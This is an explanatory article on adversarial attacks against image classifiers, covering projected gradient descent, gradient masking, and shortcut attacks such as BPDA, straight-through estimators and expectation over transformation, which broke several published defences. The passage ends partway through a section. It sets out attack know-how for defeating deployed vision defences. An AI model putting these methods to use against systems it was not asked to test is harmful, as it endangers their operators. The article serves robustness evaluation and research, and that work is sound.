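# Shortcut attacks on defended neural networks, and why a blocked gradient can look like robustness

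## Adversarial inputs, defended models and white-box attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, the attacker makes small changes to the colour values of a photograph. A person still sees a cat, but the image classifier outputs "truck". Researchers showed in 2013 that neural networks have this weakness, and they have been proposing defences ever since, but few have lasted. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a history of designers testing defences against weak attackers, only for stronger attackers to break them.

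A defence can look robust because it blocks the calculation that the most effective attacks rely on. These attacks work out how the model's error changes as each pixel changes, and follow that slope. Some defences contain a step with no usable slope, such as rounding the pixel values, which makes the calculation fail. Adversarial examples may still exist, though, and an attacker who knows the design can often compute a usable slope by bypassing that step. In this shortcut attack, the attacker bypasses the step only to compute the slope, then tests the resulting input on the full defended model.

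### The budget and the two accuracies

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that is close to the original x under some measure of distance, but that the model assigns to a class other than the true one, y. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen in advance, which is harder.

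The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far an adversarial image may differ from the original. The usual measure for images, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight of the 255 steps. This is the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 values, and the attacker may change all of them.

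Real attackers do not respect such a limit, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that limits of this kind match real threats poorly. They defend using these limits because they make a claim of robustness precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Some papers report the attack success rate instead. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that this rate covers only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, whereas robust accuracy covers all test images. A model with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate therefore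 has a robust accuracy of 45%.

A model's robust accuracy can vary greatly with the attack used to measure it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran several attacks at ε = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 model with 93.52% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 89.48% under one attack, 35.82% under another and 0.00% under a third.

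### Projected gradient descent

Training a network and attacking it both use derivatives of a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. Training takes the derivatives with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the derivatives with respect to the input. The result, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for each value in the input image, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased.

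Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way to use this information. One step of it is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) ) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, f is the classifier and y the true class. The sign function throws away the size of each derivative and keeps only its direction, so every value moves by the same amount, the step size α, whichever way raises the loss. Π is the projection: any value that has drifted more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the permitted range, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to that limit. The attacker repeats this for some tens or hundreds of steps, often from several random starting points within the budget. (A single step of size ε, with no repetition, is the older fast gradient sign method.)

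PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so it still works when the derivatives are tiny. It fails when they have the wrong sign or are exactly zero, since the sign of zero is zero and the image doesn't change.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that any model resisting PGD would also resist every other attack that relies only on gradients. But the networks they tested had informative gradients, so the evidence does not carry over to a model whose gradient is blocked.

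### A defence in front of the classifier

Many defences leave the classifier f unchanged and put a processing step g in front of it, so the defended model is f(g(x)). The step g might be an image compressor or a denoiser, and its designer usually wants g(x) to look much like x, without whatever the attacker added.

On the forward path, the image x enters g, the cleaned image g(x) enters f, f produces a score for each class, and the loss compares those scores with the true class. The backward path runs the same route in reverse. It starts at the loss, passes through the layers of f from last to first, arrives at the cleaned image, and then has to pass through g to reach the pixels that the attacker controls. The chain rule makes this a product. With z standing for g(x),

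∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y)

The first factor, J(x), is a table of the derivatives of each output value of g with respect to each input value. The second factor is the gradient at the cleaned image, which is informative for an ordinary classifier. If J(x) is all zeros, the product is zero whatever the second factor is. The path from loss to pixels is then gradient-free, even though the forward path still carries the attacker's changes to the classifier. Shortcut attacks exploit this mismatch. The best-known, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), uses the real g in the forward pass and a differentiable substitute in the backward pass.

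### What the attacker knows

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows the defense's design, because designs leak. The defender may keep secret only a small piece of information that is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as a fresh random draw for each input.

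In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and defence, but not the results of random draws made when the model runs. In a query attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST divides query attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence in each class, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label. Recent methods often need fewer than a thousand queries.

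A transfer attack needs less access to the target, because the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports an early demonstration against a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by Amazon. The attackers used 800 queries to train a substitute model and computed adversarial examples on it with a large perturbation budget of 0.3. The hosted classifier misclassified 96.19% of them.

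An attack is adaptive if its designer built it for the particular defence, after asking why existing attacks might fail on it. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box, but a white-box attack need not be adaptive. Somebody can have every weight of a model and still run PGD with its default settings, without looking at what the defence does. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) makes a finer distinction than most papers, separating attacks that can only request the input gradient from attacks that also use the architecture and weights. A shortcut attack needs the second kind of access, because the attacker must know where a component is to bypass it.

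### Random defences and expectation over transformation

Some defences resize, shift or add noise to each image at random. A gradient computed for one random draw may then be useless for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), comes from work on physical objects by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They wanted an adversarial example that would survive changes of angle, lighting and camera, so they optimised the average result over all those changes. If t is one transformation drawn from a distribution T, the attacker follows

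∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

where E is the average over T. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker estimates that by drawing n transformations afresh at each step. The best-known product was a 3D-printed turtle, which a standard classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) only reduces noise in the gradient. The average of twenty zero gradients is still zero, so an attacker needs both EOT and a shortcut against a defence that is random and non-differentiable.

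### AutoAttack

Designers who test their own defences have every chance to choose a weak attack or a bad step size without noticing. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take those choices away. It is a fixed package of four attacks, three that use gradients and one that uses queries:

- APGD with cross-entropy loss is PGD with an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls, with the search resuming from the best point so far.
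- Targeted APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss uses the same search to push the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. The loss is a ratio of gaps between raw class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect it.
- FAB-T, the targeted form of a method from Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change that alters the class.
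- Square, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues' *Square Attack* (2019), recolours randomly placed square patches and keeps each change that lowers the true class's lead over its rivals, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein drop FAB and average 20 gradients per APGD step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

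AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published papers, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. It does not adapt to each defence, which makes it easy to apply but means it can miss weaknesses that a tailored attack would find. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

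### Why a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound

A defender wants to know the share of test images for which *no* permitted change causes an error. Nobody can check this by trying every change, because even if the attacker keeps to whole colour steps, a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255 has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. So an evaluator searches for a change that causes an error and counts the images on which the search fails.

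The two possible outcomes for an image carry different weight. If the search succeeds, the evaluator holds an adversarial example, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once. A failed search may mean that no adversarial example exists, or that this search was bad at finding it. Every image of the second sort inflates the score. Hence, on the same test images,

accuracy under the best possible attack ≤ accuracy under the attack actually run

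and a better attack can only lower the estimate. To bound the true figure from below takes a proof, which certified defences supply for models built to allow one. Where both bounds exist they can lie very close. For one certified model of handwritten digits, at a budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a proven minimum of 93.32% and measure 93.96% with AutoAttack, so the truth lies somewhere in that gap of 0.64 points. Most defended models have no such floor.

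An apparent gain in robustness can come entirely from the choice of attack, as two entries on the public leaderboard RobustBench show. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The entry below it, MeanSparse, adds an extra operator to the same network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, about 1.6 percentage points higher. APGD with BPDA then reduced its score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operator.

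### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial inputs exist for a model but its gradients do not lead an attacker to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* uses the term for models that lack "useful gradients" and tests one case, defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a network's gradients around its training images. The fast gradient sign method failed when the attackers computed it on the distilled network directly, but the network was still vulnerable to images they computed on an undistilled substitute and transferred to it.

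Masking can also arise by accident, from rounding alone. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum in which the true class's term is multiplied by p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class, and every other term is multiplied by the probability of its own class. As p approaches 1, all these factors approach 0, and in a computer's finite precision they become exactly 0. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy. APGD with cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while targeted APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made ordinary PGD work again. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes the same zero gradients in networks that became fully confident while training on voting data.

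A gradient-free *path* is a route through a model that carries no useful derivative back to the input. Such a path does not by itself stop a gradient-free *attack*, which is a method that uses no derivatives, such as Square. This makes gradient-free attacks a natural check for masking, though some are better suited to it than others. Boytsov and colleagues also use a version of PGD that estimates each slope from two queries, one with a group of pixels nudged up and one with it nudged down. If the model's output is flat between those two points, the estimate is zero and the attack stalls just as ordinary PGD does.

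## How rounding blocks an attack and a shortcut restores it

Rounding is about the simplest defence that blocks a gradient. A model with two pixels, small enough to follow by hand, shows why PGD fails on a rounded image and how a shortcut restores the attack.

Take the image x = (0.70, 0.40). The defence g rounds each pixel to the nearest quarter, which gives z = g(x) = (0.75, 0.50). The classifier f then computes

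score = z₁ − z₂ − 0.1

and outputs class A if the score is positive, and class B otherwise. The true class is A and the score is 0.15, so the defended model gets the image right. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the attacker may set the first pixel anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80 and the second anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50. The attack succeeds if it brings the score down to zero or below.

### Why the ordinary attack never moves

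A graph of rounding is a staircase. Every input between 0.625 and 0.875 comes out as 0.75, so nudging the first pixel from 0.70 to 0.71 changes nothing. The slope is zero on each tread of the staircase, and at the edges, where the output jumps by 0.25, no slope exists. J(x), the table of derivatives of the defence, is therefore all zeros, and the chain rule gives

∇ₓ score = J(x)ᵀ · (1, −1) = (0, 0)

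From the factor (1, −1), which is the classifier's own gradient, the attacker would know to lower the first pixel and raise the second. But rounding has a gradient of zero, and multiplying by it makes the whole product zero. PGD takes the sign of zero and adds nothing, so after a hundred steps the image is still (0.70, 0.40), and the evaluator counts it as having withstood the attack.

The permitted range does contain errors, though. Two edges of the staircase run through it, at 0.625 for the first pixel and at 0.375 for the second, and they divide it into four regions with these scores:

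| | Second pixel below 0.375 (rounds to 0.25) | Second pixel above 0.375 (rounds to 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel below 0.625 (rounds to 0.50) | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| First pixel above 0.625 (rounds to 0.75) | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The region with the negative score covers an eighth of the first pixel's range and five-eighths of the second's, or about 8% of the whole. PGD stays wherever it starts, so a random start finds the region only by landing in it. Ten random starts would succeed a little more than half the time. Random starts are practical for two pixels, but not when many pixels have to change together. If an error needed ten pixels to cross an edge together, and each had a one-in-eight chance, about one random start in a billion would find it.

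### Treating rounding as the identity

An attacker who knows that g only rounds can leave it in place on the forward path and, on the backward path, pretend that it did nothing. In the formula, this means replacing J(x) with the identity matrix, which is the table of derivatives for a function that returns its input unchanged. The gradient becomes (1, −1) and PGD can move. With a step size of 0.04, the attack goes like this:

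| Steps taken | Image x | Rounded image g(x) | Score with rounding | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.70, 0.40) | (0.75, 0.50) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.66, 0.44) | (0.75, 0.50) | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | (0.62, 0.48) | (0.50, 0.50) | −0.10 | 0.04 |

After one step, both pixels still round to their original values, so the attack appears to have achieved nothing. The next step moves the first pixel below 0.625, its rounded value drops from 0.75 to 0.50, and the class flips. The attacker has used 0.08 of the 0.1 allowed. The error is genuine because the score of −0.10 comes from the model with its rounding in place. The identity was used only to choose a direction.

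Without rounding, the same image scores +0.04, which is still class A, and the attacker could bring the score to zero only at (0.60, 0.50), the extreme corner of the permitted range. So the defence has made things worse, expanding a single vulnerable point to 8% of that range. Rounding removes a change that stays on one tread, as it did in the second pixel, but it can enlarge a change that crosses an edge, as it did in the first pixel, where a change of 0.08 became 0.25.

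Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured both effects in a real network. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images and compared the first layer's output for each clean image and its altered version, with and without rounding that output to 3 bits (eight levels). When the attack budget ε was small, rounding brought the two outputs closer together, but above 3/255 it pushed them further apart. Rounding does more harm in later layers because a perturbation grows as it passes through a network. Under a single-step attack at ε = 8/255, a network with full-precision values kept 39.3% accuracy, while one of the same design with 4-bit rounding kept only 19.0%, although their clean accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

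### Why the substitution works

Athalye and colleagues derive the shortcut from a property that most defences of the form f(g(x)) share, namely that g(x) ≈ x. If g is close to the identity, they reason, its derivative is roughly the identity's derivative, which is 1. The chain rule then reduces to

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the image through g, computes the gradient of the undefended classifier at the result, and uses that gradient to change the original image. The differentiation software doesn't have to handle g, so g could be an external program such as an image compressor.

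As calculus, the derivation has a gap. Two functions can have nearly equal values and quite different slopes, and rounding is an example: it stays within 0.125 of the identity, but its slope is 0 where the identity's is 1. The argument holds for slopes averaged over a distance. Since rounding moves no value by more than 0.125, changing a pixel by h gives

g(x + h) − g(x) = h + error, where the error is at most 0.25 in size

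When h is tiny, the error can dominate this difference. As h grows, the average slope, which is the difference divided by h, gets closer to 1. In the example, each pixel's rounded value rises by 0.25 across a permitted range of 0.20, an average slope of 1.25. The identity's slope of 1 is a fair estimate of that, and far closer than the exact derivative of 0. An attacker who plans to move some distance needs the average slope over that distance, and the slope at the starting point can be useless for estimating it.

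PGD also keeps only the sign of each derivative, so it makes no difference whether the true average slope is 1.25 or 1, as long as it is positive. For rounding, the average slope can never be negative, because raising a pixel's value either raises its rounded value or leaves it unchanged.

The shortcut predates its use in attacks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named it the straight-through estimator and credited it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted to train networks with neurons that output only 0 or 1, whose derivative is also zero almost everywhere. The estimator passes the gradient back through the hard threshold as if the threshold returned its input unchanged. They noted that the estimator is clearly biased but has the right sign for a single layer of such neurons,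 though this is not guaranteed when the gradient passes through more layers of them. One rounding step in front of an ordinary classifier is therefore a favourable case for the attacker.

They tested the estimator on a network for recognizing handwritten digits, in which 2,000 on-off gates controlled which parts of the computation ran. About a tenth of the gates were open at a time. The straight-through version had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven they compared, which they called a surprise. The best conventional design had an error of 1.60%. A variant that also scaled the gradient by the slope of a smooth curve did worse than the version that copied the gradient unchanged.

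Researchers use the term "straight-through" in two ways. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a crude version, which gives the blocked function a constant derivative of about 1, from a version derived from a probability model of random binary neurons. It also notes that the crude version is a special case of surrogate gradients, a wider family in which any smooth function can supply the missing slope. Attackers usually mean the crude version.

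It takes one line of code. Lin and colleagues write it as

y = x + stop_gradient[ g(x) − x ]

where stop_gradient is a standard instruction that tells the software to treat whatever is in the brackets as a constant. On the forward pass the two x terms cancel and y equals g(x) exactly. On the backward pass the bracket contributes nothing, leaving the derivative of x, which is 1. For the first pixel in the example, y = 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75, with a slope of 1.

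The same construction works with other substitutes. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses it to fit simulations in which one of many reactions fires at each step. The forward pass picks one reaction, and the backward pass differentiates a soft, weighted version of that choice. The resulting gradient may be biased, but it worked for optimisation in every application the paper presents.

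### BPDA for any layer

Rounding at the input is a special case. The component that blocks the gradient may be in the middle of a network, and if its output is very different from its input, the identity doesn't work as a substitute. Athalye and colleagues developed a general method, BPDA, from the same idea.

Suppose a layer g receives u and outputs v = g(u), and that g has no useful derivative. The attacker chooses a differentiable function s with s(u) ≈ g(u), and then repeats the following steps:

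1. Run the current image forwards through the whole defended model, with the real g in place, and store what each layer receives and outputs.
2. Compute the loss and carry its gradient back through the later layers in the normal way, as far as v.
3. At the blocked layer, multiply that gradient by the derivatives of s at u, in place of the derivatives of g. If s is the identity, this passes the gradient on unchanged.
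4. Carry the result back through the earlier layers to the pixels.
5. Take a PGD step and project the image back into the budget.
6. Run the new image through the intact model, and stop if the class is wrong.

If a model has several blocked layers, the attack needs a substitute for each. It usually takes more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because the substitutes make each step slightly inaccurate. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. They say BPDA can also help when a layer is differentiable but its derivative gives the attack a poor direction.

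A bad choice of s can waste steps or make the attack fail, but it cannot produce a false success, since step 6 uses the real model. An attacker can therefore use a rough approximation, but an evaluator has to choose s carefully, because a failed BPDA attack may only mean that s was a poor substitute. Much of the later work on shortcut attacks is a search for substitutes that follow a particular component more closely than the identity does.

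*advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) provides the method as a software wrapper. The user supplies the defence and either a substitute function or the backward calculation itself, and the wrapper returns a module with the original forward pass and the new backward pass. Any gradient attack in the toolbox can then run on the wrapped defence without modification.

### Why the real component stays in the forward pass

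Athalye and colleagues also tried replacing g with s on both the forward and backward passes and attacking the resulting smooth model. They found this completely ineffective against one defence, PixelDefend, and many times less effective than BPDA against another, thermometer encoding.

Part of the explanation is that a gradient depends on where the attacker computes it. A classifier behind a quarter-rounding step can receive only 25 different two-pixel images, because each pixel has five possible values. The classifier's behavior between those 25 points doesn't affect the defended model, but an attack that leaves out the rounding computes its gradients there. This makes no difference in the worked example, because the score has the same slope everywhere. In a deep network the slope changes from point to point, so the gradient at (0.70, 0.40) may point in a different direction from the gradient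 at the rounded point (0.75, 0.50).

The attacker also can't tell whether the attack has worked. Without rounding, the score at (0.62, 0.48) is +0.04, so the attack seems to have fallen short although the defended model has already failed. The opposite mistake, thinking the attack has succeeded when the defended model still works, matters more for a defence that cleans up images. A few steps may be enough to fool the undefended classifier with a change that the cleaning would have removed. Its loss is then high, and nothing pushes the attack towards a change that would survive the cleaning. If the real g stays in the forward pass, the loss remains low while the cleaning works, and the attack keeps searching.

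Seen this way, replacing g in both directions gives a transfer attack, with the smooth model as the source.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that results from a defence's design, rather than masking that a network learns during training. They describe three kinds and a way around each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Rounding causes them, and numerical instability can too. They can also occur when every operation is differentiable but the gradient doesn't help the attacker. One detector of adversarial images measured the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours. An attacker can differentiate those distances, but different neighbours become the nearest as the image changes, so the gradient for the current set is a poor guide. Attackers use BPDA to get around shattered gradients.

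**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices when they run, and attackers can overcome them by averaging over those choices with EOT. One such defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off neurons in each layer. The original evaluation used an attack that took only one gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each, reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

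Another defence enlarged each photograph by a random amount and padded it with a random border. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and the model kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a wider attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step of their attack and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times they tested it.

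**Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next round. Together, the rounds act as one extremely deep network, and the chain rule computes its gradient by multiplying one factor per round. If each of 3,072 rounds shrank the gradient by 10%, the product would be around 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores such a small number as exactly zero, so PGD stalls just as it does on rounding.

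The remedy for this third kind is reparameterisation. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the defence leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Searching over z, with the image set to x = h(z), gives

f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

and the defence drops out of the calculation. The gradient passes through h and f once each, however many rounds g would have taken.

Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, replaces each input with the closest image that its generator can produce. The generator is a network trained to turn lists of random numbers into images of digits. An image that came from the generator should pass through the defence unchanged, so the generator can serve as h. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's outputs for images that were close to a given digit and that the classifier got wrong. They succeeded every time, with an average change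 of 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for the classifier without a defence.

The real Defense-GAN withstood these images, partly because it didn't always find the closest generated image, as its designers had intended it to. Its imperfect search moved the adversarial images away from where the attacker had put them. BPDA, run against the actual search, did better but still left 55% accuracy.

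The pairing of problems and remedies is loose in any case. PixelDefend suffers from vanishing gradients, and BPDA broke it without any reparameterisation.

### Nine defences from 2018

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and seven of those relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of the seven completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly.

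| Defence | Images | Budget | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (average) | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | stochastic | 0% |
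| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | handwritten digits | 0.005 (average) | vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | none | 15% |

Budgets marked "average" limit the root-mean-square change over the whole image, and the others limit how much any single value can change. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some designers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the figures here are for each defence alone.

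Local intrinsic dimensionality is the detector based on nearest neighbours, and its designers never proposed it as a defence. Athalye and colleagues beat it without a shortcut. They ignored the detector and attacked only the classifier, aiming for high-confidence wrong answers. The detector passed 97% of the resulting images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

BPDA did the work against thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend.

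#### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to make the network respond less linearly to its input, since one theory held that excessive linearity causes adversarial examples. Ordinary PGD cannot run on such a code, so they designed an attack for it. Under that attack, at ε = 0.031, accuracy was 50% with the encoding alone and about 80% when they added adversarial training.

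The identity function cannot replace this encoding on the backward pass, because the encoding turns each number into ten. Athalye and colleagues instead used a ramp for each level, which is zero until the pixel's value passes that level and then rises with the value. With the ramps on the backward pass and the real encoding on the forward pass, accuracy for the encoding alone fell to 1% at ε = 0.015, half the original budget, and to 0% at the full budget.

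The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. The designers had trained the model against their own weaker attack, which did not make it resistant to a better one. In the original results, adversarial examples transferred from another model had already cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the supposedly stronger white-box attack did. Athalye and colleagues list a transferred attack outperforming a white-box one as one of five warning signs of masking.

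#### Input transformations

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) processed photographs before classifying them and argued for blocking the gradient. They wrote that a median filter is probably a weak defence because an attacker can differentiate through it, and that a strong defence should be non-differentiable and random.

They tested five transformations. The three simple ones were random cropping, JPEG compression, and reducing each colour value to 3 bits, which is the same rounding as in the worked example but with eight levels instead of five. The two more elaborate ones rebuild the image. Total variance minimisation discards about half the pixels at random and finds the smoothest image that fits the rest. Image quilting assembles the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing each at random from the ten closest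 matches in a library of a million patches.

The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights but did not know that a transformation was in use. When the attacks changed an image by 6% of its overall magnitude, cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting each kept between 31% and 50% accuracy, depending on the attack. Against one attack, a combination of all three kept 51.51%, compared with 1.84% for a rival model that used a form of adversarial training.

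Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker that knowledge. They used the identity on the backward pass for bit reduction and JPEG, EOT for cropping, and both for total variance minimisation and quilting. At a budget of 1%, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, accuracy with the best transformation fell from over 60% to 0%. The attack was targeted, and it moved every image into the wrong class that the attacker had picked for it.

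The argument for non-differentiable defences fails here because it assumes that the attacker needs the derivative of g, but the shortcut only requires that g(x) ≈ x. This problem applies widely because defenders can hardly avoid meeting that condition. A transformation that changed images beyond recognition would also ruin the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs. After corresponding with the designers of quilting, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that it may offer slightly more protection than the other transformations if the attacker does not know exactly how it works.

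#### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) based *PixelDefend* on the observation that adversarial images are improbable. They trained a generative model, PixelCNN, which estimates how likely each pixel value is given the pixels before it. The defence replaces each value in turn with the most probable value within 16 colour steps of the original, then passes the "purified" image to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the strongest attack they tried reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% without the defence and to 46% with it. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

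Those attacks targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the full system by writing out the purification as one long differentiable network. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours of computing for 100 images, the attack returned the original images unchanged. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find, though they published their code and invited others to try. But the attack failed for the same reason as in the two-pixel example, because it had no usable gradient to tell it how to change the images.

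Athalye and colleagues avoided backpropagating through the long network. They ran the purification on the forward pass, used BPDA to bypass it on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 9%. They used a close relative of PixelCNN because a trained version of it was available. They also argue that making an attack take ten times as long does not make a defence more robust.

#### Adversarial training

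The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients both rested on adversarial training. The version from Mądry and colleagues runs PGD on the training images throughout training and adjusts the weights to classify the results correctly. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is any change within the budget and E is the average over the training data. Nothing in this procedure puts a blocked component between the loss and the pixels. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy below what its designers had claimed, and it held at 47%.

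The accuracy claimed for cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network partly on adversarial examples computed for a first, also held up. But its designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% at ε = 0.015, a budget at which the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%.

Even with adversarial training, the classifier got more than half the test images wrong under attack. Athalye and colleagues also noted that researchers had found adversarial training difficult to scale up to ImageNet, and that training against one measure of distance gives only limited protection under others. Adding PixelDefend, a defence that blocks the gradient, to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than the classifier by itself.

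## A trained front end with a skip connection that gradient attacks fail to break

Most of the broken defences from 2018 had a part that obviously spoiled the gradient, such as a rounding step or a random choice. Boytsov and colleagues built a defended model with no such part. Software can differentiate every operation in it, and the gradients that reach the pixels are neither zero nor infinite. Even so, PGD barely lowers the model's accuracy, but an attacker who ignores one component can reduce it to zero.

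The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 gives its main goal as exposing weaknesses in AutoAttack, and the work was not proposed as a defence.

### The front end and its training

The front end g is a DnCNN, a network that other researchers designed to remove random noise from photographs. It passes small filters over the image and returns an image of the same size. A skip connection carries the input past these filters and adds it to their output, so

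g(x) = x + r(x)

where r(x) is the correction that the filters compute. (Some network designers call this link a "shortcut connection", but it is part of the model and has nothing to do with a shortcut attack.)

Skip connections usually help gradients to flow. Write R(x) for the table of derivatives of r, and z for the cleaned image g(x). The chain rule then gives

∇ₓL = ∇_z L + R(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L

The first term is the classifier's own gradient, which reaches the pixels unchanged through the skip connection. Rounding eliminated that term, but nothing in this front end can, so in theory gradient masking seems very unlikely here.

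Boytsov and colleagues placed the front end before an already trained classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and adversarially trained only the front end. They used the training objective from Mądry and colleagues, but with a tiny learning rate, around 10⁻⁶, and for at most one epoch (one pass through the training images). Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally takes dozens of epochs. They also left out the denoising losses that had helped train an earlier front end of the same design.

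The recipe worked in every experiment, across three image datasets (CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, and ImageNet) and several classifier designs. These included ResNets, which are convolutional networks with many skip connections of their own, and a vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. After such light training, g(x) stays very close to x and accuracy on clean images hardly changes.

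### Two ways round the front end

Both bypasses rely on g(x) ≈ x. The first is PGD with a straight-through gradient, a variant of BPDA. The usual version computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image g(x), but Boytsov and colleagues compute it at x, so the front end has no influence on the direction of any step.

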